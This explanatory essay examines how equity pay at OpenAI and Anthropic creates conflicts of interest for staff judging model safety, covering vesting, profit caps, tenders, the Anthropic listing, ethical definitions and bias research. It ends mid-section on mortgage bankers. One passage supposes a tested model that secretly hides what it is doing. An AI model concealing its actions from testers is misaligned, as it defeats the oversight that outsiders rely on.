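# Conflicts of interest for employees of AI labs whose products pose risks to outsiders

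## How AI lab employees come to own shares, and what a restructuring changes

A person has a conflict of interest when they owe someone sound judgement and have another interest that could distort it, whether or not it does. Employees of the leading artificial intelligence (AI) companies may have one. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, pay their staff partly in shares or rights to shares, and the rising value of those shares has made thousands of people rich, at least on paper. Both companies also warn that AI could badly hurt outsiders, meaning people who don't work for the company or own any of it, and who may never have used its products.

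Anthropic warned in its prospectus, the document a company must give investors before selling them shares, that advanced AI "could pose catastrophic or existential risks to society" if developers handle it irresponsibly, as quoted in NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). Financial Express' *Sam Altman calls 2026 an ‘ill-advised moment’ for OpenAI IPO, eyes 2027* (2026) reports an interview in which Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called it "unacceptable" to take something like a 10% chance of killing everybody by the end of the decade.

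So an employee may help judge whether a new model is safe while owning something that would lose value if the model were judged unsafe. The strength of this conflict of interest depends on the details of the employee's pay, starting with what they own.

### Grants and vesting

Young companies tend to be short of cash and hope to be worth far more later, so they pay staff partly in equity. They usually grant stock options or restricted stock units. A stock option is a right to buy a share later at a set price, called the exercise price, which is normally the share's estimated value on the day of the grant. A restricted stock unit is a promise of a share, for which the employee pays nothing.

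Anthropic's options show how the first kind pays off. In 2024 the company granted options at an average exercise price of $1.30, according to *Anthropic IPO to mint thousands of millionaires*, a Reuters report in The Business Times on the company's filing. Someone with 10,000 of them would pay $13,000 to exercise them all and would receive stock worth $830,000 at the $83 a share that investors paid in November 2026, a gain of $817,000 before tax. If the share price had stayed below $1.30, the holder would have left the options unused.

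Employees earn a grant by staying with the company, usually in instalments over several years. This is called vesting, and somebody who leaves early normally forfeits whatever has not yet vested. The Business Times reports that on 30 September 2026 Anthropic's option holders had paper gains of $119 billion, of which about $73 billion had vested. The other $46 billion or so still depended on people continuing to work there.

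Restricted stock units in private companies often carry a second condition, that the company must list on a stock exchange or find a buyer. Anthropic's units seem to have worked this way. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires* (2026) notes that the company would have booked $2.9 billion of expense for these units if it had listed on 30 June, which makes sense only if listing met a condition of the units. The company had a further $23.7 billion of expense to recognise over an average of about 2.1 years, a rough guide to how long the unvested units will keep tying people to the company.

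Anthropic offered equity to administrative staff and executives as well as researchers. The Business Times found a May 2024 job posting for an administrative role (calendars, conference logistics, expense claims) that offered a salary of $140,000 to $190,000 and described equity as "a major component of the total compensation". The chief financial officer, Krishna Rao, received 14 million options that year, worth roughly $1 billion at the listing price range before exercise costs and tax. But options from 2023 and earlier had an average exercise price of 52 cents, and Andrew Benson, who runs Hill, a marketplace for private-company shares, expects junior staff who joined early to do better than senior staff who joined just before the listing. How much an employee stands to gain or lose with the company's value is therefore a poor guide to how much say they have over a model's release.

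### OpenAI's profit cap and its removal

How much a grant can eventually pay also depends on the company's legal form, so a restructuring can change the payout for all employees at once. OpenAI, the main example, began in 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory and later added a for-profit subsidiary under the nonprofit's board. From 2019, the subsidiary's staff held profit units, which are claims on a share of future profits, instead of ordinary shares.

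Those profits were capped. Under the old structure, any profit above 100 times the value of an investor's original holding would have gone to the nonprofit, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*. Transformer gives that figure only for investors, whose cap is a multiple of the money they put in. An employee who receives units as pay has put in no money, so the cap needs another base, most obviously the units' value on the day of the grant. The example below assumes that base and the same 100-fold limit. It illustrates how a cap works and is not meant to describe the contract terms of any actual OpenAI employee.

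Suppose an employee's units are worth $100,000 at the start and their value then grows 300-fold, to $30 million. With a cap at 100-fold, the employee keeps $10 million and the remaining $20 million goes to the nonprofit. Without a cap, the employee keeps all $30 million. More generally, if the starting value is *v* and the growth multiple is *m*, the capped holder receives min(*m*, 100) × *v*, the nonprofit receives whatever lies above that, and the uncapped holder receives *m* × *v*. (This ignores tax and the issue of new shares, and it treats a rise in value as if the company had paid it all out as profit.)

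| Growth in value | Capped holder keeps | Nonprofit receives | Uncapped holder keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50-fold | $5 million | nothing | $5 million |
| 100-fold | $10 million | nothing | $10 million |
| 300-fold | $10 million | $20 million | $30 million |

A 100-fold cap on returns makes no difference until a holder's return reaches that level. Beyond it, a capped holder has no further financial reason to want the company to grow, while an uncapped holder gains as much from each extra dollar of value as before. Removing a cap therefore changes staff incentives only if the company becomes enormously valuable, which is presumably also when its systems would be most powerful.

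The earliest holders, who had bought OpenAI shares seven years before, saw them rise more than a hundredfold, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's internal share sale minted roughly 75 multimillionaires*, a summary of reporting by the Wall Street Journal. Employees who joined later, in 2024 for example, were still far from a gain of that size.

Investors had pushed OpenAI to restructure so that they could own shares without a profit cap. The $6.6 billion they gave it in late 2024 would turn into debt if it didn't, as Gioino reported in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (2026). In October 2025 OpenAI's profit-making arm became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns with a stated public purpose and the interests of those the company affects. The restructuring removed the profit caps, and employees, investors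 and the nonprofit now all hold ordinary equity that rises and falls in proportion to the company's value.

Transformer reports that the restructuring left the nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, with 26% of the company, a stake worth $130 billion at the time. Microsoft holds 27%, worth $135 billion. Employees and the other investors together own around 47%, which Transformer does not break down further. The foundation also has a warrant, a right to receive more shares if OpenAI's valuation reaches a certain milestone. OpenAI did not publish the number of shares, so the public cannot work out how far the warrant could make up for the foundation's lost claim on profits above the cap. People still disagree about whether the nonprofit got a fair deal.

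Individual holdings vary widely. Altman is reportedly taking no equity in the new company. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said in court that his shares were worth roughly $30 billion, according to The Decoder.

### Selling shares in a private company

A private company's shares have no public market, and its employees generally cannot sell them to whomever they like. They wait for a tender offer, in which the company or outside investors buy shares from staff at one price and under set conditions. Those conditions determine how much of their stake employees can turn into cash and how much stays tied to the company.

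In October 2025, more than 600 current and former OpenAI employees sold $6.6 billion of shares in a tender offer, which was separate from the 2024 funding of the same amount. Sellers had to have held their shares for at least two years. OpenAI had recently raised the limit per person from $10 million to $30 million at investors' request, and The Decoder reports that about 75 people sold the full amount. Those 75 would have received about $2.25 billion, or about a third of the total, leaving an average of roughly $8 million for each of the others. The limit restricts the largest holders most, since $30 million is a thousandth of a stake the size of Brockman's.

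The company was almost certainly valued at $500 billion in October 2025. The Decoder's article on this sale also mentions $852 billion, but that figure comes from a funding round in March 2026. Business Standard's *Anthropic taps IPO lawyers as it races towards listing ahead of OpenAI* (2025) gives $500 billion for October. The ownership figures imply the same valuation, since 26% of the company was worth $130 billion and Microsoft's 27% was worth $135 billion. Neither calculation uses the tender's own price per share, so some doubt remains about the valuation used in the sale itself.

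By the next tender, in August 2026, OpenAI's valuation had reached $852 billion. Part of the increase was the $122 billion that investors had put in that March, so existing shares had gained less than the 70% the two valuations suggest. Current and former employees sold about $7 billion of stock, according to CTech's *OpenAI lets employees cash out $7 billion as IPO plans remain uncertain*, which cites Bloomberg. OpenAI bought the shares itself, whereas the buyers in earlier sales had included the investment firms Thrive Capital and SoftBank.

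Anthropic also ran tenders, and the terms of its 2025 buyback, at a valuation of $61.5 billion, were much tighter. Current and former staff with at least two years at the company could sell up to 20% of their shares, with a limit of $2 million each, according to The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month*. In a far bigger sale in April 2026, shareholders, including current and former employees, sold about 180 million shares at $25.91, for some $4.66 billion in total, according to IBTimes UK's account of the filing. In November, investors paid $83 for the same kind of share. People who sold in April made their finances safer but gave up more than two thirds of the November price, which may help explain why staff do not always sell everything they can.

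OpenAI's employees still get cash for their shares mainly through tender offers. The company filed confidentially for a listing in June 2026. In August its finance chief, Sarah Friar, told staff that OpenAI "will be a public company in 2027", and in September Altman ruled out 2026, citing the work needed on safety and alignment, according to Financial Express. In late November NPR still described the plans as delayed, and The Business Times' *Anthropic prices blockbuster IPO at US$83 a share* (2026) expected a listing as early as 2027.

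### Anthropic's listing

Anthropic was the first to hold an initial public offering (IPO), a company's first sale of shares to the public. Its shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. The evening before, it had priced the offering at $83 a share for 980 million shares, of which existing holders were selling about 23.6 million and the company the rest (Anthropic 2026). Most news reports give the value of those shares, $81.3 billion. The banks managing the sale also used their full option to buy another 147 million shares, which brought the total to 1.127 billion shares, or about $93.5 billion, when the offering closed on 20 November (Anthropic 2026). NPR puts a separate private placement, a sale to selected investors, at a further $26 billion.

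Most of that money went to the company, but the listing also put a public price on the equity employees already held. The widely repeated estimate is that about 5,300 employees hold equity worth $232 billion, an average of nearly $44 million each. That figure excludes the seven co-founders, according to both Mint's *Anthropic IPO windfall* (2026) and Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's 5,300 employees are worth over $50 million each after blockbuster IPO* (2026). The prospectus figures that Financial Express reproduces give each founder between 241 and 245 million shares. At $83 a share, that is about $20 billion each and about $141 billion in total, though the counts include some options and, for chief executive Dario Amodei, some shares that he can vote but may not own.

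The $232 billion needs some care. Mint shows what it consists of: 1.77 billion options and just over a billion restricted stock units, all multiplied by $83. That multiplication takes no account of what employees must pay to exercise their options, which at an average of $2.91 comes to around $5 billion. More importantly, it counts awards that have not vested. It is closer to a measure of what staff stand to gain if they stay and the price holds than of what they have. (Anthropic also issues its employees a special Class E share, but the company's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives it votes on a few matters and no economic rights, so it adds nothing to the stake.)

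The average is also a poor guide to any one person's stake. Anthropic has not disclosed how its equity is divided among its staff, so outsiders have had to model it. Hill estimates that about 600 employees hold more than $100 million each and that about 5,100, or 96% of the staff, hold more than $1 million, according to IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic IPO Makes Most of Its Workers Millionaires*. Sacra, a research firm, puts the number with at least $1 million much lower, at roughly 2,800 current and former employees. Much of the gap probably arises because Sacra counts only vested equity and assumes a somewhat lower company value. On either estimate, stakes worth more than several years' salary are common at Anthropic.

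After a company lists its shares, insiders are usually bound by a lock-up, a period of typically three to six months in which they have agreed with the company and its banks not to sell. Anthropic staggered its lock-up. Employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their holdings on the first day of trading, and may sell up to another 35% after the company publishes its 2026 results. Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry* puts the first-day allowance, which also covers former employees, consultants, and non-founder directors and officers, at a maximum of 316 million shares, worth about $26 billion at the offering price. The founders must generally wait until the company publishes its third-quarter results for 2027 or a year after the prospectus, whichever comes first, though they may transfer up to 29% of their shares about six months earlier.

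After those two windows, an unusual rule lets most employees sell only through a trading plan that fixes the number of shares, the price and the date in advance. US regulators require at least 30 days between setting up such a plan and the first sale, and Anthropic is making many employees wait 60, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday*. The rule is meant to prevent insider trading. An employee who learns on Monday that a model has failed a safety test cannot sell on Tuesday before the public hears about it. This protects other investors, but the employee's wealth still depends on the test result, and if anything depends on it more, because the employee has to keep the shares while the news comes out. Even an employee who sells as much as allowed in both early windows still holds 55% of their original stake afterwards.

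Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 on their first day of trading and closed at $97.17, reducing the value of the average holding from about $59 million to about $51 million. The price has since dropped further. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) puts the company's market value at $1.76 trillion at the first close and nearer $1 trillion by 28 November. The real fall may be smaller, because the earlier figure seems to include employees' options and restricted units and the later one may not.

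### Why Google and Meta are different

Google and Meta also build advanced AI models and pay their staff in stock, but an employee's wealth there depends less on any one model. Both companies have been publicly traded for years, so employees can sell shares soon after they vest, except during blackout periods around financial results. Both also earn most of their revenue from advertising. Anthropic has no such second business, so its revenue depends on demand for Claude. That revenue was running at $81 billion a year by the end of October, according to The Business Times.

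Suppose that delaying a model for safety reasons cuts the value of a company's AI business by 10%. If AI is the whole company, an employee with $10 million in shares loses $1 million. If AI accounts for a fifth of the company's value, the same employee loses $200,000, and could have sold most of those shares already. The difference is one of degree, because investors increasingly value Google and Meta for their AI too, and a researcher there with a large unvested grant may still have a lot at stake.

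## What a conflict of interest is, and which employees have one

A conflict of interest requires both an interest and a judgment that the employee owes to someone. Owning shares whose value depends on a model is therefore not enough. Someone who maintains Anthropic's payroll software may own as much stock as a colleague who tests whether Claude could help build a weapon, but only the colleague has to judge how dangerous Claude is. Most of the disagreement is about the judgment rather than the interest.

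The term "conflict of interest" is fairly new. Davis and Johnston (2009), in *Conflict of Interest in Four Professions*, date the first court case that used it in roughly today's sense to 1949, and they think no ordinary English dictionary had an entry for it before 1971. Professions still use the term differently, but much of the academic discussion starts from one of two accounts of it.

### The accounts of Davis and Thompson

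According to the philosopher Michael Davis, a person has a conflict of interest when they are in a relationship that requires them to exercise judgment on another's behalf and they have an interest "tending to interfere with the proper exercise of that judgment". Davis first published his account in 1982. This standard version of it is given in Dudzinski's *Conflict of Interest in the Professions*, a review of a book Davis co-edited.

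In *Commentary on "Boundary Between Professional Engineering Society and State Licensing Board"*, Davis discusses an engineering society that offers to pay for travel, rooms and meals when the state board that licenses engineers comes to a joint meeting. The offer is worth perhaps $500 per person. Davis thinks it could give the board a real conflict of interest, because its members might later view the society "with a friendlier eye than the facts justify".

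Dennis Thompson, a political theorist at Harvard, started from the purpose of a job instead of the person it serves. He defines a primary interest as what someone's role requires them to serve, such as a patient's welfare or the validity of research. A secondary interest is any other interest, typically money, that could influence their professional judgment. Under his 1993 definition, quoted in *Financial Conflicts of Interest in Biomedical Research* (Spevick, 2003), a conflict exists when the secondary interest "tends" to influence that judgment unduly. In *The Challenge of Conflict of Interest in Medicine* (2009), Thompson refers to a substantial risk of such influence, which people can reasonably believe exists because of what has happened in similar cases.

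The Institute of Medicine, a US advisory body on health, drew on Thompson's work when it set up a committee on conflicts of interest. The committee's definition, published in 2009 in the National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*, covers any circumstances in which a secondary interest might unduly influence someone's "professional judgment or actions" where a primary interest is at stake. The committee judged what counts as "unduly" case by case and set no numerical threshold.

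Davis and Thompson would usually agree about who has a conflict. But Davis's definition requires the person to be judging on someone's behalf, such as a client, an employer or a state, while Thompson's requires only a purpose that the judgment should serve. A scientist who misreports a drug trial may have no client but has still failed the purpose of research. Most people exposed to an AI model are nobody's client, so Thompson's definition fits their case more easily.

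Davis's definition also covers only judgment, so it leaves out people who judge correctly and then act badly. A tester might be certain that a model is dangerous but keep quiet because of their shares. Carson (2004), in *Conflicts of Interest and Self-Dealing in the Professions*, raises a similar counterexample. He expects Davis to call it a breach of loyalty rather than a conflict of interest, but he would call it both. His definition depends on whether an interest makes it difficult for people to carry out the official duties of their position. The Institute's committee seems to cover the same cases with the words "or actions". Schwab (2019), in *Defining Conflicts of Interest in Terms of Judgment*, stays closer to Davis but describes the threat to good judgment in the broadest terms.

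Davis and Thompson also disagree about appearances. Davis calls a conflict merely apparent if the person can show that they lack the interest, or that it gives them no reason to judge differently. A tester who everyone assumes owns shares could settle the matter by proving that they own none. Thompson advises against contrasting apparent conflicts with actual ones, because the contrast encourages people to think they have no conflict until they give in to it. He thinks every conflict involves appearances, because outsiders can't see a decision-maker's motives.

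For AI companies it works best to combine the two accounts, taking the owed judgment from Davis and the risk from Thompson.

### What a conflict of interest is not

A conflict of interest exists before anybody has done anything wrong. If the prospect of stock options actually distorts a professional's judgment, Thompson calls the result "emphatically the victory of the wrong interest" and treats it as a different offence, such as negligence or scientific misconduct. Davis, as quoted by Carson, thinks that a bribe generally creates something worse than a conflict of interest, at least disloyalty and perhaps a crime. But the mere offer of a bribe can create a conflict, because the person must then make the decision knowing that one answer would bring the bribe.

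A conflict of interest comes from a person's position and doesn't imply greed. An employee who wants money for a parent's medical care has the same conflict as one who wants it for a yacht. The National Academies committee counted professional advancement, recognition and favours to family and friends as secondary interests, and called most such interests legitimate within limits. It thought rules should focus on money because money is easier to measure and regulate, though not necessarily more corrupting than other interests.

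It is harder to separate ordinary pay from a conflict of interest. The philosopher Michael Bayles, also quoted by Carson, argued that every professional has a conflict with every client, because professionals want income and leisure. A surgeon paid per operation gains by operating too often, and a surgeon on a salary gains by operating too little. Bayles may well be right that no payment system removes this problem, but if all of these cases count as conflicts of interest, the term no longer distinguishes some professionals from others.

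For AI staff, it is more useful to ask whether their pay depends on what they decide. A tester on a $300,000 salary earns the same whether a model passes or fails, provided the tester wouldn't lose the job over a bad result. But the tester's shares may be worth less if the model fails. By contrast, a bonus for finding dangerous behaviour would be an ordinary incentive, since it rewards the tester for doing the job, although a large enough bonus might encourage false alarms.

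The committee used a separate term, "conflict of commitment", for problems that come from dividing working time between jobs. A researcher who teaches at a university every Friday may work fewer hours than they owe their employer, but the teaching gives them no reason to misjudge a model.

Two duties can also conflict when no private interest is involved. The committee calls this a "conflict of obligation" and gives the example of a doctor who must keep a patient's contagious disease confidential but also wants to protect the person the patient might infect. An AI researcher who has promised confidentiality and then finds a serious flaw in a model faces much the same choice. Lawyers say "conflict of interest" when one lawyer represents both sides of a case, but Davis and Johnston point out that this would be a conflict of obligation in the Institute's terms.

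### Why having a conflict is not misconduct

*Conflict of interest*, an entry in the business ethics encyclopedia CEBE, explains that being in a conflict is not unethical, but failing to do the right thing about it can be. Lawyers regularly find that a new client would put them in a conflict, and their profession has long censured only those who take the client without dealing with the conflict properly. AI employees are even less at fault for having a conflict, because their employer chose to pay them in shares.

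Whether someone has a conflict of interest depends on the risk that their situation creates. Under Mike Martin and Donald Gabard's definition, which Dudzinski quotes, it is enough that the interest would significantly threaten a typical person's performance in the role. People who hear that they have a conflict often answer that they would never let money influence them. They may be right, but they still have the conflict. How far stakes distort judgment is a separate question, on which psychology and economics offer a good deal of evidence.

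The National Academies committee also explained that rules on conflicts leave motives unexamined because nobody can reliably infer them from the many small decisions that make up professional work. A serious attempt to do so would be slow and would invade people's privacy. Thompson adds that decision-makers are not always fully aware of their own motives.

Most of the people affected by a safety decision can't assess it, and experts may not be able to until after the damage. This makes it hard to do what some people ask and judge them by their results instead, such as whether an AI model's release went well. The committee also cared about public confidence, since people may reject even a sound decision if the person who made it stood to gain.

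Sometimes it is better to leave a conflict in place. Davis notes that some conflicts are so trivial, and so expensive to avoid, that the client is better off keeping the agent. The committee describes a more serious case, in which a scientist who holds the patent on a new treatment may also be the person who best knows how to test it safely. AI companies have this problem on a large scale, because most of the people who understand a new model well work for the company that built it and own some of that company.

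### Whether employees owe outsiders anything

Employees owe their legal duties mainly to their employer. The code of the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE), a US body, requires engineers to act for employers and clients "as faithful agents or trustees". If AI researchers had no other duties, shares would bring their interests closer to their employer's, which is one reason companies grant them, and a researcher with a large holding would have less of a conflict than one with none. So for most staff, shares create a conflict of interest over public safety only if those staff also have a duty to outsiders.

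An employee's primary interest, in Thompson's terms, may come from the company's stated mission. OpenAI's is "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity", and people who take a job there could be said to accept that purpose. The mission also matters because the company states it publicly, which encourages outsiders to trust the company.

A company writes its own mission and can rewrite it. Ebrahim, a professor of management at Tufts University, noticed that the mission in OpenAI's tax filing for 2024 no longer contained the word "safely". (OpenAI still mentions safety when it discusses the mission on its website.) A mission this broad also rules out very little. An employee can sincerely believe that humanity benefits most if their own company wins, and so conclude that the decision that makes their shares more valuable also serves the mission. A mission is some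 evidence of what staff have agreed to serve, but it is a weak protection for anyone else because the company can change it.

The law gives a firmer answer for directors of nonprofits and public benefit corporations. Ebrahim explains that a nonprofit's board must uphold its mission, and that board members of a tax-exempt charity may not enrich themselves from its earnings. The duties of a public benefit corporation's directors include serving shareholders' financial interests, so weighing shareholders' returns against public safety is a conflict of obligation. A director's own shares are still a secondary interest. OpenAI's 2025 restructuring agreement is stricter, requiring the company's board to consider only the mission, and not financial issues, when it decides on safety and security.

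But these duties fall on directors, and a researcher owes them at most indirectly. They are loose even for directors. The board of a public benefit corporation decides how much weight to give each interest and which harms to report. Under the law in Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, only shareholders with large enough holdings can sue the directors for balancing those interests badly. Ebrahim adds that OpenAI's boards will be hard to hold to account for safety when the mission doesn't mention it.

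Professional codes also apply to more junior employees. The NSPE's first rule is that engineers must "hold paramount the safety, health, and welfare of the public". The 2018 code of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) similarly treats the public good as the primary consideration. Davis and Johnston report that engineers have argued about who "the public" is, and that the most popular view includes everyone who lacks the knowledge, power or opportunity to protect themselves fully from what engineers do. That description fits outsiders to an AI company well.

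The NSPE code also restricts pay that depends on success. Most engineering codes once banned such pay completely. After antitrust cases in the 1970s, the NSPE narrowed its ban to circumstances in which the pay may compromise an engineer's judgment. In those circumstances, neither a client nor an employer can waive the ban. Davis and Johnston explain that engineers might take chances they shouldn't if their income depended on what the employer counts as success, such as releasing a product by a certain date. The rule concerns commissions, so it is hard to read as a ban on share grants, but the same reasoning applies to an AI researcher whose shares rise when a model ships on time.

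The codes bind few of the people who build AI. Only about a fifth of US engineers hold a licence, because those who work in large organisations generally don't need one. A researcher trained in mathematics or physics may belong to no professional body. Even someone the ACM has expelled can still train models.

An engineering scandal of the 1970s suggests that acting under a conflict of interest can be wrong even when no rule forbids it. Engineers who volunteered on a committee of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers, which sets technical standards, served their own employers faithfully while they had a conflict of interest as committee members. They apparently broke no rule then in force, because the society was neither their employer nor their client. Most engineers still thought the volunteers had done something an engineer should not do. The society lost a $7.5 million judgment,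 and most engineering bodies then changed their codes to cover such cases.

This leads to the idea that everyone has a duty not to endanger others, whatever their contract or profession. The duty applies to a physicist at OpenAI as much as to a licensed engineer, and no company can cancel it by changing a mission statement. But it covers too much. A driver who is late for a meeting has a duty not to run people over and a reason to speed, but nobody would say that the driver has a conflict of interest. Davis's definition also requires a duty to exercise judgment on someone's behalf, and a duty to avoid harming people is not obviously a duty of that kind.

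The general duty works better when combined with another idea from engineering. Davis and Johnston hold that the main moral wrong a conflict threatens is "a betrayal of justified reliance". Pedestrians can watch for a speeding car, but outsiders can't inspect an unreleased model or prevent its release, so they have to rely on whoever inspects it. An employee whose job includes judging a danger to these outsiders plausibly owes them an honest judgment, while other employees owe them only what everyone owes. Many employees have this moral duty without having a legal one. Carson, who ties conflicts to the official duties of a position, might accept fewer of these cases as conflicts of interest.

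Outsiders also can't excuse the conflict. Davis allows someone with a conflict to go on if the person they are making judgments for gives informed consent. A company consents to its employees owning shares when it grants them, but the people who would bear the risk have not agreed to anything. A public agency's consent doesn't protect the public either, so the NSPE code requires engineers who advise such agencies to stay out of any decision in which they or their organisation have an interest.

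### Seven people at or near an AI company

A director of a nonprofit that controls an AI company has the clearest duty. The charity's purpose is the director's primary interest, and shares in the AI company would be a secondary one. Directors who own no shares still have a conflict of obligation if they also sit on the company's board and the two organizations need different things. When Ebrahim wrote, all but one of OpenAI's board members sat on both the foundation's board and the company's.

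The chief executive decides when to release a model and how much to spend on testing it. Dario Amodei's holding in Anthropic is an obvious secondary interest. Sam Altman is reportedly taking no equity in OpenAI, but he would still gain standing and influence if the company did well, and Thompson counts those as secondary interests too.

Risk evaluators judge whether a model is safe to train, use or release. They have a conflict of interest even if employees owe outsiders nothing. The company has asked them for an accurate verdict, so accuracy is the primary interest of the job, but their shares in the company could lose value after a bad result, which gives them a reason to be lenient. The duty to outsiders matters most if managers would privately prefer a lenient verdict, because loyalty to the employer then no longer protects the public.

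Researchers who train models are employed to make them more capable and may never be asked for a formal opinion on safety, but they make many decisions that few colleagues check. The National Academies committee observed the same thing about the lead scientist in a drug trial, who makes countless, often hidden choices, such as whether to attribute a patient's bad reaction to the drug. Similarly, a researcher training a model may have to decide whether its odd behaviour is a bug to patch or a warning to report. The researcher has a conflict of interest over that decision, but probably not over technical settings that don't affect safety.

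A billing engineer might own $20 million of Anthropic stock and have no conflict of interest over model safety, because the engineer makes no judgments about the model that the stock could bias. That would change if the engineer noticed payment records suggesting that a banned customer had bought access through another firm. Reporting it could cost the company revenue, and outsiders would depend on the engineer's decision.

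A safety researcher who has no shares but whose career is at stake also has a conflict of interest, because promotion and reputation are secondary interests. It is hard to say which way this conflict will bias the research, since a reassuring result may please a manager and an alarming one may make the researcher well known. An employer can count someone's shares but has no comparable way to measure a desire for recognition.

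Davis's definition no longer applies straightforwardly to a former employee who criticises the company, because they have left the relationship that created the original duty. But a person who speaks in public as an expert invites people to rely on them again. The NSPE code requires engineers who make technical statements for an interested party to name that party and reveal their own interest, and the same standard seems fair for former AI staff.

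The direction of the interest also matters. A critic who still holds the company's shares stands to lose money if people believe the criticism, which makes it more credible, though listeners may wonder whether the critic has held something back. A critic who now works for a rival has a reason to exaggerate. If a critic does both, the two interests partly offset each other, but listeners cannot tell by how much. Unlike people exposed to a bad release decision, listeners can look for other evidence before they decide what to believe.

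### Ranking the roles by discretion

Thompson treats a conflict as generally less severe for a laboratory technician than for the scientist in charge, because the technician has less discretion over important decisions. The Institute's test of severity covers discretion, the size of the interest, and the size of the possible harm. The table ranks the seven roles from the most discretion over a model's risk to the least, to show where distorted judgment could do the most damage.

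| Role | What the person can decide about the risk | When there is a conflict of interest |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executive | When to release a model, and how much testing to fund | Nearly always, even without shares |
| Nonprofit director | Whether to stop a release or change the leadership | If they hold shares or have another private interest |
| Risk evaluator | What to test, and how to describe the results | Whenever their shares could fall on a bad result |
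| Model-training researcher | Whether to report or patch odd behaviour | On decisions that bear on safety |
| Safety researcher without shares | Which dangers to study, and what to report | When a finding could help or harm their career |
| Billing engineer | Almost nothing | Only if they come across a danger |
| Former employee | Nothing inside the company | When they advise the public as an expert |

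Some of these rankings are debatable. A nonprofit's directors may be able to overrule the chief executive, and that formal power would put them first, but they meet occasionally and get most of their information from the people they supervise. A risk evaluator would rank higher at a company whose leaders always follow the evaluator's advice, and lower at one where a second, independent team repeats the tests.

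## How a financial stake affects judgement and willingness to speak

Owning shares gives an employee a reason to be lenient about a model's risks, but they may not act on it. Suppose a tester finds that a new model sometimes hides what it is doing. Owning shares might lead the tester to sincerely conclude that the behaviour is harmless. Or the tester might believe the model is dangerous and write a mild report anyway. Anyone who would have raised the alarm may also have already left the company, or never applied.

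A stake can therefore change what people believe, what they say and do, and who works at the company. The right remedy depends on which of these happens. For example, a safe way to report problems helps a tester who is afraid to speak, but not one who has honestly stopped worrying.

Nobody appears to have published a study of whether equity changes the safety judgments of AI lab staff. Such a study looks feasible, because evaluators who do the same job can own very different amounts of stock if they joined in different years, and a company could compare how they rate the same test results. For now, the evidence comes from mock lawsuits, auditing, banking and companies that make food and medical products.

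### How an interest changes what people believe

In one type of experiment, researchers randomly assign people to the plaintiff's or the defendant's side of a lawsuit and ask them to read extensive material about the case. Each side tends to think that an outcome in its own favour is fair. Babcock and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, reviewed their own and their colleagues' experiments of this kind and concluded that this bias makes negotiations break down. They traced the bias to people evaluating information selectively. They also reported a similar bias about fairness outside the laboratory, in negotiations between teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania.

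Selective evaluation can easily occur in safety testing. If a model behaves dangerously in 3 trials out of 100, an evaluator can ask whether the test was badly designed, whether the situation was realistic, and whether a real user would ever cause the same behaviour. These questions are reasonable, but the evaluation would be biased if the evaluator asked them about bad results and accepted good results without checking.

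Auditors resemble risk evaluators more closely than litigants do. Investors rely on them to check a company's accounts, but the company hires and pays them. In *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010) gave 139 auditors from one of the four largest US accounting firms five cases in which the rules had no clear answer. They asked half to imagine that the company had hired them, and the other half that they worked for an outside investor. The first group approved the company's accounting 29% of the time, compared with 21% for the second.

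The difference is modest, but the auditors had nothing real to gain and good reason to be careful. They had all recently come from Arthur Andersen, an accounting firm that shut down after a conviction for obstructing justice, and the consent form they signed had "Auditor independence and bias" in its title. The auditors' own estimates of the correct figures differed in the same direction, but that difference was not statistically significant.

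The second experiment tested whether people believe their own biased judgments. Moore and colleagues put 112 paid volunteers into groups of four, each with a buyer and a seller of a fictional company and an agent to advise each of them. After giving their public advice, the agents wrote a valuation that only the experimenters would see. The experimenters asked them to be as impartial as they could, and paid them an extra $3 if they came within $3 million of a panel of professors' valuation, which was $14 million. Sellers' agents still valued the company at $17.6 million on average and buyers' agents at $9.8 million.

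The agents gave biased answers even when unbiased ones paid better, which suggests that they believed what they said. They also underestimated the bias. Buyers' agents thought that their role had lowered their valuations by an average of $130,000, but those valuations were $4.2 million below the experts'. In a third experiment, 57% of agents bet that their valuation was within $1.5 million of the experts' figure, and only 25% were right. People who say that their shares don't affect their judgment may be sincere, but they are in a poor position to know whether it is true.

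In the experiment, differences in the agents' financial incentives had no significant effect on their private valuations. Some received a fixed fee, some earned more if their client got a better price, and some hoped for further business from the client. Working for one side was enough to bias them, even when they gained nothing from that side's success. An AI company could therefore take away every evaluator's shares and still have evaluators biased towards its product.

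But the financial incentives in this experiment were tiny. Agents whose pay depended on the price earned 50 cents for each $1 million of it, so the results are weak evidence about the effect of a $10 million stake. The study could also easily have missed a moderate effect, because it had only 56 agents, or about nine for each of the six combinations of role and pay. Moore and colleagues suggest that people who take a side for money can explain their choice to themselves without changing their beliefs, whereas people who take a side for social reasons tend to adjust their beliefs to match. If that is right, a large and obvious stake might affect what employees say more than what they think.

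*Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) uses the term "moral seduction" for the way conflicts of interest compromise professionals without their noticing. This theory would explain why the rules for auditors did not prevent the accounting scandals of the early 2000s, since penalties would not deter auditors who did not know they were doing something wrong.

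### What mortgage bankers did with their own homes

The years before the 2008 financial crisis provide a test with much more money at stake. Banks packaged home loans into securities and sold them to investors, and critics later suspected that the people doing this knew house prices would crash. In *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble*, Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2014) checked how these people had bought and sold their own homes, because someone who expected a crash would at least have avoided buying more property.

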